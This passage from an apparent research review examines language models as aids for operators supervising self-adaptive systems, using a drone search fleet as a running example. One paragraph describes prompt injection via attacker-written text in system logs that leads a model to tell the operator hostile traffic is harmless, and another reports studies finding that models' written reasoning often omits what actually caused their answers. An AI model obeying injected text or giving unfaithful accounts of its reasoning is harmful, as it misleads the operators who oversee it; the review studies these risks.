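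A language model can explain a controller's action more usefully if it receives the terms the controller used to calculate that action. The review includes a system in which a language model explains a PID controller, a type many machines use to hold a steady speed, temperature or height, from its settings and errors. A PID controller adds together three terms, based on the present error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. Suppose a drone should be at 40 metres and is at 38. The present error adds 4 units of thrust, the accumulated error adds 3 because a downdraught has been pushing the drone down for a while, and the last term subtracts 1 because the drone is already climbing, so the controller adds 6 units. If the model receives all three terms, it can explain that much of the extra thrust is compensating for a lasting disturbance. If it receives only the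 height and the thrust, it will probably give the explanation that the drone is climbing because it is too low, which is true but omits the downdraught the operator needs to know about.

The same applies to drone 4's turn away from the ridge. Each row of the table adds to the data in the row above.

| Data the model receives | What it can report | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Drones can change area when a forecast shows too little battery | Whether this happened |
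| The log entry for the turn | Drone 4 left the ridge for the valley | Why |
| The readings at that moment | The wind had risen and battery use was up to 3 points a minute | Whether the program acted on these readings |
| The forecasts, the goals and the rejected options | Staying would have left 7%, the limit is 20% and the valley leaves 21% | Whether the forecasts were right |

The system has to save these data when it makes the decision. If the model looks up the wind a minute later, it may explain the turn with a reading that the program never had. Even with all the data, the model can omit the decisive fact or invent one, so the display should show key figures taken directly from the record beside the generated text.

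A neural network does not produce a list of reasons that can be saved. Li and colleagues suggest training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and using the language model to help explain the tree. The explanation is then faithful to the tree, but it describes the network only where the two agree. Operators are most likely to ask about unusual decisions, and the tree may have been trained on few examples of those.

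Log explanations come closest to an operator's daily work. Experienced engineers liked the ones in the review, even though the same method was rather poor at detecting anomalies, as the next section describes. Other systems draw diagrams from text or build dashboards on request. These could help an engineer who is investigating an incident. For someone who watches a screen all day, a layout that keeps changing is a drawback, because she can no longer notice at a glance that something has moved. (COMPASS, covered in a later section, adapts the explanation to the user.)

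### Sharing the work

Most of the task-allocation systems in the review divide work among AI agents or robots, so they do not have to estimate a person's availability, stress or skill. MetaGPT, for example, assigns the jobs in a software project, from requirements to testing, to different language-model agents. Li and colleagues call for more analysis of what users can do and what effect involving them has.

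A system could also try to infer the operator's intentions. ProAgent, another example from the review, infers a teammate's intentions from their actions, updates its beliefs as they act, and plans around them. If the drone operator zoomed in on the ridge, such a system might fetch the ridge forecasts before she asked. But an operator on the loop spends most of her time not acting, and her silence could mean that she agrees, hasn't noticed or has left the room. A system that always treated silence as agreement would become more confident as she paid less attention.

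Help can also come at the wrong moment. *To Help or Not to Help* (Tanneberg, Ocker et al., 2024) presents Attentive Support, in which a robot sits at a table with two people, follows the scene and their conversation, and uses a language model to decide when to help and when to stay silent. A similar assistant would suit an operator who receives a proposal every 20 seconds, but she would need to know what its silence means. If it says nothing about drone 4's turn, she can't tell whether it found the turn harmless or failed to consider it.

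AI Chains, also from the review, is more promising for supervision. It splits a task into steps, passes each step's result to the next, and lets the user edit both the steps and the intermediate results. The user can also compare alternatives side by side. In the drone example, this would let the operator correct the cause of a bad decision. Suppose she learns that the wind on the ridge has dropped. She could veto drone 4's turn, but the program would still have the wrong wind speed for the other five drones. If she corrects the wind reading instead, the program recalculates that drone 4 can finish the ridge and land with 23%, and it uses the corrected wind speed to plan the other flights.

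A mistaken correction from the operator would also spread widely. Li and colleagues warn that human-corrected data could cause faults elsewhere in the system, so the program should check the corrected value against the other sensors and show the operator what will change before using the value.

### One instruction from end to end

A design for handling typed instructions can combine parts of these proposals. Suppose the drone operator remembers at ten to two that the village school has a sports day, and types "keep the drones away from the school until three".

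1. The language model writes a formal rule: for every drone, at every moment from now until 15:00, the distance to the school's boundary must be at least 150 metres.
2. A checker, which is ordinary software, tests the rule against the existing goals. Drone 2 is in the valley with 36% of its battery left, and the school stands at the valley's mouth. The direct flight home takes five minutes and would leave 26%, but it passes the school. The only other way is over the windy ridge, which takes six minutes at 3 points a minute and leaves 18%. The new rule therefore conflicts with the 20% reserve.
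3. The system restates the rule in words, working from the formal version and not from her sentence. On the map it shows the closed area, the changed routes and the part of the hillside that nobody will search before three. It also asks what to do about drone 2. She could let it pass the school once, accept a landing with 18%, or reduce the distance to 100 metres, which leaves room to fly past on the far side of the valley and land with 24%.
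4. She chooses 100 metres and confirms. The program replans the flights, and the rule expires at three.

Each step can fail in its own way.

| Step | How it can fail | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| She types the instruction | She means the cameras, not the drones | A question about her purpose |
| The model writes the rule | It picks the wrong school or the wrong time zone | The map and the restated rule |
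| The checker tests it | Nobody ever wrote down the goal that it breaks | Her own knowledge |
| The system restates it | The words are right but the rule is wrong | A fixed template for the wording |
| The system previews the effect | The forecast is wrong or out of date | A new check when she confirms |
| She confirms | She approves without reading | Planted mistakes during training |
| The program applies the rule | A drone has lost its radio link | A confirmation from each drone |

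The checker is the most reliable part, but it can establish only that the rule is compatible with the other rules, so a rule about the wrong school would pass. The map helps more with that kind of mistake, because the operator knows where the sports day is.

The misunderstanding about cameras is harder to find. If she is worried that the drones will film children, a drone 150 metres away with a zoom lens could still film them while obeying the rule. The rule, the restatement and the map would all match, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Asking her "Is this about noise, safety or filming?" might reveal it, but too many such questions would make typing slower than flying the drones by hand.

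The rule also has to be a hard constraint. If the system only penalized violations, as PlanCollabNL does with the back pain, a drone would fly over the sports field whenever the system scored the detour as worse than the penalty.

Delay is another difficulty. Typing nine words at 40 words a minute takes about 14 seconds. If the model then takes one to nine seconds and the operator reads the preview in ten, she confirms after 25 to 33 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 250 to 330 metres in that time, so it could reach the school she wants it to avoid before she finishes reading the preview.

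Up to that point the operator is in the loop, so if a phone call keeps her from answering, the drones continue flying over the school. It would be better for the system to apply the rule immediately to the five drones that can obey it safely, let her undo that change, and wait for her answer only about drone 2.

### Interventions that end by themselves

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should plan for temporary interventions like this one from the start. The idea builds on a 2017 article he wrote with Albrecht Schmidt. He defines "intervention" more narrowly than it has been used so far, as a change that ends after a set time or event or applies only to a single case. This excludes emergency stops and permanent changes of settings.

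Herrmann's best example is the automatic brake in trucks. It sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off near junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a preset time and signals when it is active again. People also hesitate to use an emergency stop if restarting is slow and expensive, so an operator with no other way to intervene may let a doubtful action continue.

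He distinguishes six levels of intervention by how much planning they require. For the drone operator they might look like this:

1. pause a drone until a helicopter has passed;
2. fly a drone by hand around a mast;
3. lower a drone's speed limit for the current search;
4. change the wind limit to see what happens;
5. close an area to the drones for a period later in the day;
6. change a rule that affects several drones, and allow for the side effects.

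The school instruction is at the sixth level because it affects the whole fleet and drone 2's battery in particular. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan and carry out tasks and did not measure the effort involved.

The list suggests that a language model would be useful at the higher levels, where the operator could type a sentence instead of searching through hundreds of settings. At the first level, a button is faster and cannot misunderstand her. Most of the effort at the higher levels, however, is in working out the consequences, and the preview that helps with this comes from the planner, not the language model.

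Herrmann also lists requirements for the interface. It should make clear when an intervention starts and ends and who is in control during it. The operator must be able to start an intervention quickly, end it early and undo its effects. The system should record each intervention, ideally with her reason, because a frequent one suggests that someone should change a setting permanently. For example, if she closes the same school area every weekday, the closure should be added to the map. Her employer must also support interventions, since people seldom reject a machine's decision if they expect to get into trouble for it.

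Herrmann suggests, among other things, that the system be allowed to end an intervention that might lead to danger. This conflicts with the work on rescue drones, where Cleland-Huang's group wanted to prevent a drone from undoing its operator's commands on the next pass of the loop. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the operator or the system is more likely to be right about the danger. At a minimum, the system should tell the operator that it has taken back control, and why.

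According to Herrmann, no complete interface of this kind exists yet, so nobody has been able to test whether one improves supervision. Laboratory studies are also difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can anticipate or easily reproduce.

### A second system to supervise

One objection to all these proposals is that a language model is itself opaque. An operator who already has trouble following the self-adaptive system would also have a language model whose reasoning she can't inspect at all, and she would have to notice when either was wrong.

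The usual response is to give the model a small task whose result people and software can check. In the school example, the model only translates, and the operator can see the 150 metres without needing to know how the model arrived at it. This works less well for explanations. People and software can test a rule against a map and a battery forecast, but they often cannot test a paragraph about why drone 4 turned unless the system has saved the figures behind the decision.

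Kara and colleagues compared a design that gives the language model a small role with one that gives it a large role. In the embedded design, ordinary code monitors the system and carries out changes, while the model separately determines whether an adaptation is needed and, if so, which one. In the agentic design, the model runs the whole loop and decides when to read the status, look up past actions, make a change or do nothing. They tried both designs on DeltaIoT and on a simulated network infected with malware, where cutting links slows the infection but leaves the network less connected.

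The agents were more flexible but had no visible boundary between analysis, planning and execution. With the embedded design, a supervisor can see whether the model wrongly found that no action was needed or chose a bad remedy for a real problem. The reasoning an agent may write between its actions is also generated text and may not give their actual causes, even though it makes the agent look more open. Kara and colleagues conclude that language models can be a fallback or a temporary manager when no expert rules exist. Their tests had no human operator, so the advantage for supervision is inferred from the design.

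### Invented content, delay and variation

Language models sometimes produce statements or commands with no basis in their data. Li and colleagues consider this problem easiest to handle at design time, when people can check the output before anyone uses it. They call for rigorous care when a model directly produces the final result while the system runs, which in their view includes supporting humans on the loop. Giving the model relevant documents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

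Checks written in ordinary code catch some of these errors. In the experiments by Kara and colleagues, such checks rejected between 6% and 60% of the changes the models proposed for DeltaIoT, and between 44% and 90% for the infected network. They rejected none of the changes proposed by the expert rules. Many of the bad proposals broke simple limits, such as raising a transmitter's power above its maximum. The models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may break such limits less often. The checks cannot catch a proposal that is permitted but harmful. To catch those, Kara and colleagues suggest running a short simulation before execution.

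Their loop skips an adaptation step if it cannot interpret the model's output, and ignores changes that break a limit. This is safe for a system that will try again soon, but it would be a bad way to handle an operator's command. If the software discarded the rule about the school without telling the operator, she would believe that the area was closed.

Delay is a more serious problem for some uses than others. Expert rules took about two milliseconds per decision, while median times were one to nine seconds for the embedded models and 11 to 45 seconds for the agents. An embedded model would use between 5% and 45% of a 20-second veto window, and an agent would leave the operator nine seconds at best. Li and colleagues list remedies including smaller models, faster hardware and fixed rules for frequent requests. For supervision, it may be simpler to prepare explanations in advance and never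 route stop commands through a language model.

The same input can also produce different outputs. The review mentions a study of six language models whose results when processing system logs varied even with the randomness setting at zero. For commands, the model can't change a rule once the operator has confirmed it, because the system stores the rule and runs the stored version. The variation can still confuse her from one day to the next. If the model interprets "away from the school" as 150 metres on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, she can't learn what her words will do and has to read every restatement as carefully as the first. Fixed defaults for distances and times would avoid most of this.

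Li and colleagues also raise prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. System logs often contain text from outsiders, such as the addresses that website visitors request. An attacker flooding a news site could include a sentence in those requests saying that the traffic is harmless. A template would print the sentence or leave it out, but a language model might treat it as fact and tell the operator that the traffic is harmless.

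### Building a fair test

Li and colleagues identify several other gaps in their review's research roadmap. Most existing methods help people who are designing software and have time to discuss the output, so researchers would have to adapt them to live data and short deadlines. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the human on the loop was a trained expert, but self-adaptive systems increasingly serve people at home, who may need simpler explanations and safer defaults. Li and colleagues also leave open the question of who is responsible when a generated explanation misleads someone. In the school example, the operator confirmed the rule but may have had no realistic way to discover that the model had misinterpreted her.

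These uses are also hard to test. The simulated systems that researchers share, including DeltaIoT, produce the numbers that conventional planners use but often lack the descriptions and intermediate results that a language model would need to explain a decision. Some researchers have one language model grade another's answers, but models tend to give higher marks to their own output.

Researchers could fairly easily build a good test for typed commands. They could collect several hundred instructions from real operators, including some that are ambiguous or conflict with a safety limit, and have experts agree on the correct rule for each. They could then count how often the model gets the rule right, how often it asks the operator a question when it should, and how often a wrong rule passes the checker.

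## Tests of language models without operators

Researchers can score a language model's explanations, translated rules or planned adaptations without having an operator supervise a running system. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat with each new model. How much researchers can learn from them about supervision depends on what they score, as a study of system logs illustrates.

### Good explanations and poor detection

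*Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), cited by Li and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 on finding anomalies in logs. The model's detection score averaged 0.412 out of 1, yet six engineers with over ten years' experience rated its explanations at 4.42 out of 5. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so these scores are out of date, but a similar gap between them could appear with any model.

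The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Liu and colleagues divided the logs of two supercomputers into sessions of 100 entries and counted a session as flagged if the model marked any entry in it as abnormal.

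| Logs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.249 | 0.834 | 0.384 |
| Spirit | 0.290 | 0.999 | 0.450 |

(These average 0.417, slightly more than the figure in the review.) On BGL, three alarms in four were false, and the model still missed one abnormal session in six. On Spirit, it missed almost no abnormal sessions, but if 29% of sessions were abnormal, a detector that flagged every session would get practically the same scores.

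Older detectors trained on 4,000 log entries did even worse, with F1 scores of 0.27 at best. Liu and colleagues considered their model's detection unsuitable for direct use in industry.

The ratings came from a sample of 200 log entries that excluded every entry the model had got wrong, so the engineers never saw it explain a false alarm. Half of the entries tested a different task, separating the fixed wording of a log message from the values that vary. The rating of 4.42 also averages usefulness with readability. For anomalies alone, usefulness scored 4.30.

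The ratings left out the model's errors, which made sense for judging how well it explains correct answers, since the researchers had already measured accuracy. But one engineer commented that explanations would help people decide quickly whether an alarm was credible, and ratings of correct answers alone cannot confirm this. At the precision measured on BGL, three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A convincing explanation of a false alarm would waste more of an operator's time than a false alarm with no explanation. A better test would include the wrong answers and count how often engineers reject them.

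### Explaining another program's decisions

Chat4XAI is a chatbot that explains the decisions of a separate controller, whereas the model in the log study explained its own verdicts. Andreas Metzger, Jone Bartel and Jan Laufer introduced it in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023). The controller is a neural network that has learned by trial and error. Chat4XAI is built on ChatGPT and answers questions about the controller in ordinary language. Earlier chatbots for this purpose needed a list of possible questions and answers in advance.

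The researchers evaluated Chat4XAI's fidelity and stability on an example of an adaptive service. Fidelity is much the same as faithfulness, and stability generally means giving the same answer to the same question. An aid needs both, because a stable chatbot could still give the same wrong reason every time.

Chat4XAI works from the output of XRL-DINE, the charting tool that 54 software engineers tried in an earlier study, which limits how faithful its explanations can be. If the tool identified the controller's real reason in 90% of cases, and the chatbot reported the tool's output correctly in 90%, about 81% of explanations would be right at both steps, assuming the errors were independent. paluno's *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023) describes the intended audience as developers and users of such services, who can ask follow-up questions, whereas an operator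 with a 20-second veto window seldom can.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, compared several language models on explaining the decisions of controllers. The controllers had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and to land a simulated spacecraft. For each decision, the language model received the controller's situation, its action, background on the task and a list of how much each reading had influenced the action.

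The list came from Integrated Gradients, a method that starts from a neutral situation, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how much each reading changes the controller's output along the way. Suppose a controller scores the option of leaving the ridge as 4 × battery use + 1 × minutes from home. The neutral situation is calm air, with battery use at 2 points a minute and the drone six minutes from home. In the real situation, battery use is 3 and the distance is the same. The method assigns 4 × (3 − 2) = 4 to battery use and 0 to distance, so an explanation based on distance would be unfaithful.

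People then scored each explanation for soundness, meaning that its logic holds together, and for fidelity, meaning that it matches the list. Models that simply reasoned step by step often made errors. Two remedies helped:

- Larger models did better when they criticised and rewrote their explanations repeatedly, which raised soundness by an average of 23% and fidelity by 17%.
- Smaller models did better after further training on good examples, which raised soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

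Many errors can remain after gains like these. For instance, a 52% increase raises a fidelity score of 0.4 to only 0.61. The rewriting method also rewarded fluent language, which is a questionable goal for an operator aid because fluency makes mistakes harder to notice.

Belouadah and colleagues also used a language model for the scoring, and its scores agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This makes large tests practical. They also cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, in which language models that saw only a record of a controller's behaviour struggled to work out how it made decisions. This is a good reason to save the controller's internal figures for the model, as the drone example in the last section suggested.

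### Testing for the real cause

An explanation can match a list of influences on a decision and still be wrong if the list is wrong. A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. For example, if a language model explains that drone 4 left the ridge because the wind was draining its battery, testers can rerun the scenario without the wind and see whether the drone still leaves.

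1. A researcher reruns the saved decision with the original readings, and the program chooses the valley again.
2. She sets battery use back to its calm-air value and leaves everything else alone. The program now predicts a landing with 23% and stays on the ridge, so the wind did matter.
3. She restores the wind and changes something that the explanation left out, such as the position of drone 5. If the program still chooses the valley, the omission was harmless in this case.

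The test can reject a correct explanation when a decision has two sufficient causes. If a helicopter had also closed the ridge, the drone would leave regardless of the wind, and step 2 would make the wind look irrelevant. The researcher would have to remove both causes together to detect the error.

Gajcin and colleagues derived each search-based explanation of the bike-sharing controller from the controller's own behaviour, which provides a similar check. They first had to modify the simulator so that it could start from any chosen situation. Engineers can't return a live drone fleet to an earlier situation, but they can rerun a saved planning decision if the system has kept all the inputs.

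A language model could then turn such a result into a sentence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, support this use but warn that models may leave out causes, invent them or read too much into the data. They recommend a fixed output format and a step to verify the text. For drone 4, ordinary code could compare each number and named cause in the sentence with the planner's record.

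The method works much less well when a language model explains its own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how that process works. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. In the log study, doing so raised the F1 score on BGL from 0.189 to 0.307. The prompt asked for each verdict before its reason, and a language model writes in order, so a written reason cannot have affected the verdict it explains. The improvement must have come from the changed instructions or from reasons the model had already written for earlier entries in the batch.

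Changing the input is also a less reliable test for a language model than for an ordinary planner:

- The model may give different answers to identical inputs, so a changed decision could be chance.
- Small changes in spacing or punctuation can alter its answer, so the researcher may have changed more than the supposed cause.
- It may ignore the input and answer from its training. Some models still judge a text to be positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

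Repeating the test helps with the first problem. If a model moves drone 4 in 18 of 20 runs with the wind reading and in only 4 of 20 without it, the reading clearly affects its decision. If the counts are 18 and 15, the difference could easily be chance.

Another way to test a model's explanations is to plant a cause for its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for their successors, but they are low enough that a designer should not treat a model's explanation of its answer as a record of what caused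 it. Testing whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do requires experiments with people.

It is therefore safer to have a language model explain an ordinary planner's decisions than to have it both plan and explain, because the planner's reasons exist independently of the explanation and someone can check the explanation against them.

### Valid rules that are wrong

Typed instructions seem easier to test because the output is a formal rule that software can read. *Planetarium* (Max Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this, in which a language model receives a description of a simple puzzle, such as stacking blocks, and must write it in PDDL, the planning language that PlanCollabNL uses. PDDL can express the same puzzle in many ways, so the benchmark checks whether the answer matches a reference version in meaning, regardless of wording.

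| GPT-4o's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Follow the grammar of PDDL | 96.1% |
| Describe a puzzle that a planner can solve | 94.4% |
| Describe the right puzzle | 24.8% |

Only about 26% of the answers that a planner could solve were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably translate much better. Anyone reporting a new score should still give all three figures, because the first two alone would have made GPT-4o look nearly perfect.

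The same thing can happen in temporal logic, a language for rules about what must be true over time. Suppose the drone operator types "don't search the valley until drone 4 has finished the ridge". A model might produce any of these rules, where "ridge" means that drone 4 has finished the ridge and "valley" means that some drone is searching the valley.

| Rule | Meaning | If the wind stops drone 4 from finishing |
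|---|---|---|
| ¬valley U ridge | The valley stays closed until drone 4 finishes, and it must finish | No plan can obey the rule |
| ¬valley W ridge | The valley stays closed until drone 4 finishes, if it ever does | Nobody searches the valley at all |
| G (ridge → ¬valley) | The valley closes once drone 4 has finished | The drones can search the valley at once |

All three rules follow the grammar, and none contradicts itself. A checker would catch a misspelt place, an impossible combination of rules or a conflict with the battery reserve. It might reject the first rule on a windy day because drone 4 could not finish the ridge and keep its 20% reserve. If the day were calm, it would accept all three, even though the last reverses the instruction.

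The operator probably never thought about what should happen if drone 4 couldn't finish, so she couldn't say whether she meant the first rule or the second. The software can find a case where the candidate rules give different results and ask her about it: "If drone 4 can't finish the ridge, should the valley stay closed?" That question is easier to answer than a request to approve a formula. A benchmark with a single reference answer would mark one of the two readings wrong, although the sentence allows both.

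Accuracy on single sentences also overstates how well a model would handle a whole shift. If a model translated 95% of instructions into rules correctly and an operator gave 20 instructions in a shift, the chance of at least one wrong rule would be about 64%, assuming independent errors.

### Language models as planners

Some researchers let the language model choose the adaptation. In an early test, *Reimagining Self-Adaptation in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) reported "promising results" from a case study on SWIM, a simulated website whose managing system can add or remove servers and leave optional content off its pages when traffic is heavy. The study used an embedded design, so the language model did only the analysing and planning.

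Kara and colleagues describe the SWIM test as a comparison with the simulator's reactive manager on a single trace (one sequence of traffic). The test shows that the design can work but not how often, because a manager that copes with a slow rise in traffic may fail when traffic jumps. The result dates from 2024 and is best treated as historical.

The later tests by Kara and colleagues, on DeltaIoT and the infected network, repeated each configuration ten times. They also included two baselines that many tests leave out, a manager that acts at random and one that does nothing. On DeltaIoT, doing nothing gave some of the lowest packet loss but used a lot of energy, while the expert rules saved the most energy and lost the most packets. The best agent lost fewer packets than the expert rules, but this is weak evidence of good planning, since it could have achieved that by adapting less. The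 same agent also beat the random manager on both packet loss and energy use, which is more encouraging.

The agent's packet loss was 4.9 percentage points lower than that of the expert rules, but it used 2.2 more units of energy (20.6 against 18.4). It did better overall only if avoiding one percentage point of packet loss is worth more than about 0.45 units of energy. On the infected network, the agents kept about 90% of computers healthy, compared with 81% under the expert rules. The expert rules kept the network better connected, with a density of 0.89 against 0.80 for the agent built on Qwen.

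Small models have become more usable since the log study. Liu and colleagues also tried an open model with 13 billion parameters for separating fixed wording from values. It averaged an F1 of about 0.10 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with a better one, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.80. In the tests by Kara and colleagues, slightly smaller models ran on one workstation, and 94% of the best model's DeltaIoT proposals passed the checks. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a drone team could now plausibly run a planner at the ground station without an internet connection.

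On DeltaIoT, the choice of model mattered more than the design around it. Under either design, the checks rejected at most 11% of Qwen's proposals but at least 34% of Ministral's. Gemma, the largest of the three models, did worst, and all of its rejected proposals were attempts to raise the power of a transmitter already at its maximum. Kara and colleagues suggest stating the limit beside each reading, or returning a rejected proposal to the model once with the reason. Either change might remove most of these errors, but an aid that passed its tests with one model still needs testing again whenever the supplier replaces that model.

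Kara and colleagues see the main benefit as not having to write expert rules for each system. That claim is weaker for the embedded design, because its prompts contained examples taken from the expert system's decisions. The examples were meant to show the format, but the researchers observe that they seemed to affect the answers strongly. Anyone without expert rules would have to find such examples elsewhere.

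Besides delay, cost is also a limit. An agent used up to about 14,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) for each decision. At that rate, planning every two minutes would use about ten million tokens a day. Larger systems need more tokens. For the infected network, doubling the number of computers roughly quadruples the part of the prompt that describes the links.

### From a test score to a shift

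A poor score on these tests is often enough to reject an aid, because an operator has little chance of supervising well with a translator that gets most rules wrong or an explainer that names the wrong cause. A good score shows that the output is accurate on the cases tested, which justifies a trial with operators, but it does not show whether they will read the output in time or act on it correctly. A test based on the system's records also cannot show whether an aid would help with a danger that nobody recorded, such as a light on the ridge that a farmer calls to report.

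Even an accurate score can be misleading if bad adaptations are much rarer in use than in the test. Suppose an aid flags 83% of bad adaptations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Share of adaptations that are bad | Alarms that are real | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 94% | 0.88 |
| One in ten | 65% | 0.73 |
| One in 1,000 | 2% | 0.03 |

All three rows use the same aid. In the two supercomputer logs, 7% and 10% of entries were anomalies, a far higher share than an operator of a reliable system would see.

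An operator who receives a proposed adaptation every 20 seconds gets 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is bad, this aid would give her about 72 false alarms and one real one per shift. To limit false alarms to one an hour, it would have to flag no more than about one in 180 good adaptations, and about seven in eight alarms would still be false.

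## Experiments with people who rely on generative explanations

Whether an explanation helps or harms depends on whether the operator reads it carefully and believes it, so studying its effects requires experiments with people. In the experiments below, most participants answered quiz questions or judged loan applications with help from an AI system, and none supervised a running system. These experiments are still more direct evidence of how readers respond than tests without readers. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers measured, because people can like an explanation without understanding the system any better, and can feel that they understand it without catching its mistakes.

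### Explanations that adapt to their reader

COMPASS is a program that explains robots' task plans in a style that suits the reader. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, use the example of a building site where three robots and a worker share jobs such as plumbing and wiring. An ordinary planner decides who does what, and a language model explains the plan. COMPASS chooses three settings for the explanation:

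- its detail, which can be full or a short summary;
- its tone, which can be technical or casual;
- its format, which can be a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points.

The best settings depend on whether the reader is an AI expert, a finance manager or a non-expert, and on their state of mind. An engineer might want every detail in the morning but only a few bullet points at the end of a long shift.

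COMPASS can't observe a reader's attention or understanding. It assumes that another program estimates them, for instance from eye movements, and that the estimates are sometimes wrong. Vázquez and colleagues therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the true state is hidden and the program works with the probability of each possible state. The model checker PRISM then finds the settings with the highest expected utility, where the utility of each setting is

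utility = 5 + k × 15 × r^0.88

Here r is the estimated share of readers with the same profile who accept explanations with that setting:

r = (acceptances + 1) / (acceptances + rejections + 2)

The factor k is 1 if the setting fits the reader's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly fits and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, and makes an improvement in an unpopular setting count slightly more than the same improvement in a popular one.

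Suppose seven of ten readers have accepted short summaries. Then r is 8/12, and the summary's utility is about 15.5 at full fit, 12.9 at partial fit and 10.2 at a mismatch. If eight of ten readers have accepted the detailed version, its utility is about 16.6 at full fit and 10.8 at a mismatch. Suppose also that the summary fully fits an inattentive reader and is a mismatch for an attentive one, and that the reverse is true of the detailed version. If there is a 70% chance that this reader is inattentive, the expected utility is 13.9 for the summary and 12.6 for the detailed version. COMPASS would choose the summary, although more readers have accepted the detailed version. It would choose the detailed version if the chance of inattention were below about 58%.

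The main weakness of this rule is that it rewards acceptance rather than understanding. For example, a short explanation of drone 4's turn might mention only the wind, while a detailed one adds that nobody will search the ridge. An operator who has just heard about the farmer's light might reject the detailed explanation because it made her realise that the plan was bad. COMPASS would count her rejection against detailed explanations and might show fewer of them, even though this one had helped her understand the plan.

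The 5 in the formula is also open to question, because it represents the researchers' assumption that a poor explanation is better than none. The cost-benefit models described earlier allowed for harmful explanations, and some of the experiments below suggest that explanations can do harm.

### What the COMPASS study measured

Vázquez and colleagues recruited 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and four experts in finance or management. Each of these 32 participants read an explanation of a plan and rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5. They then chose their preferred settings and rated a second explanation that used them. They did this for the building site and for a farm.

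The second satisfaction rating was higher than the first in 85 of the 192 pairs, the same in 54 and lower in 53. This gain is modest, given that participants had just chosen the settings themselves. Some of the settings may also have been hard to recognise. Of the 19 people whose first explanation of the building plan was meant to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

Most participants reported that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better. However, they had read about the same plan twice by then, and the researchers didn't test their understanding. The paper describes no control group, such as people who received a second explanation with random settings. The second explanation also followed participants' stated preferences instead of COMPASS's selection, so the study could not show whether the program can identify what a reader needs.

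The study therefore gives some evidence that AI experts and non-experts prefer explanations in a style they have chosen. The four finance and management experts lowered more of their ratings than they raised, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. A stronger test would compare COMPASS's choices with a fixed style and ask readers to find the flaw in a bad plan.

### Much more confident, barely more accurate

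One way to test whether someone understands a system is to ask them to predict what it will do next. Such prediction is also part of situation awareness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. For example, someone who had seen its answer to "Do all birds fly?" might have to predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?" They predicted each answer first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

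| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The rise in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. There were 700 predictions in each condition, and random guessing would get half of them right. People also made the predictions with explanations second, so practice might account for some of the improvement. Their results ranged from two points worse to six points better, depending on how the researchers had altered the question, although the paper's abstract describes a consistent gain. People sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation.

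The large rise in confidence is the more worrying result. An operator who becomes surer of what drone 4 will do, without getting better at predicting it, sees less reason to check.

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Language models can agree well with people about whether an explanation is sound, as Belouadah's group found, and still benefit from it far more than people do. Developers who test explanations on language models to save money may therefore overestimate how much the explanations help people.

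GPT-4 explained its own answers here. Garlan's robot study used templates to report the planner's actual trade-offs and found a much larger benefit, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### When the advice is wrong

Having a language model explain another program's decisions doesn't prevent over-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. A separate AI system gave advice that was right 70% of the time. Participants decided on their own first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.

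The researchers assigned participants to five groups of about 61. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore explanations, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most or what change would have reversed the advice. One of these groups used a dashboard, and two used scripted chats, one of which discussed the participant's own reasons. The last group could ask GPT-4 anything, and GPT-4 used the same explanation tools to answer.

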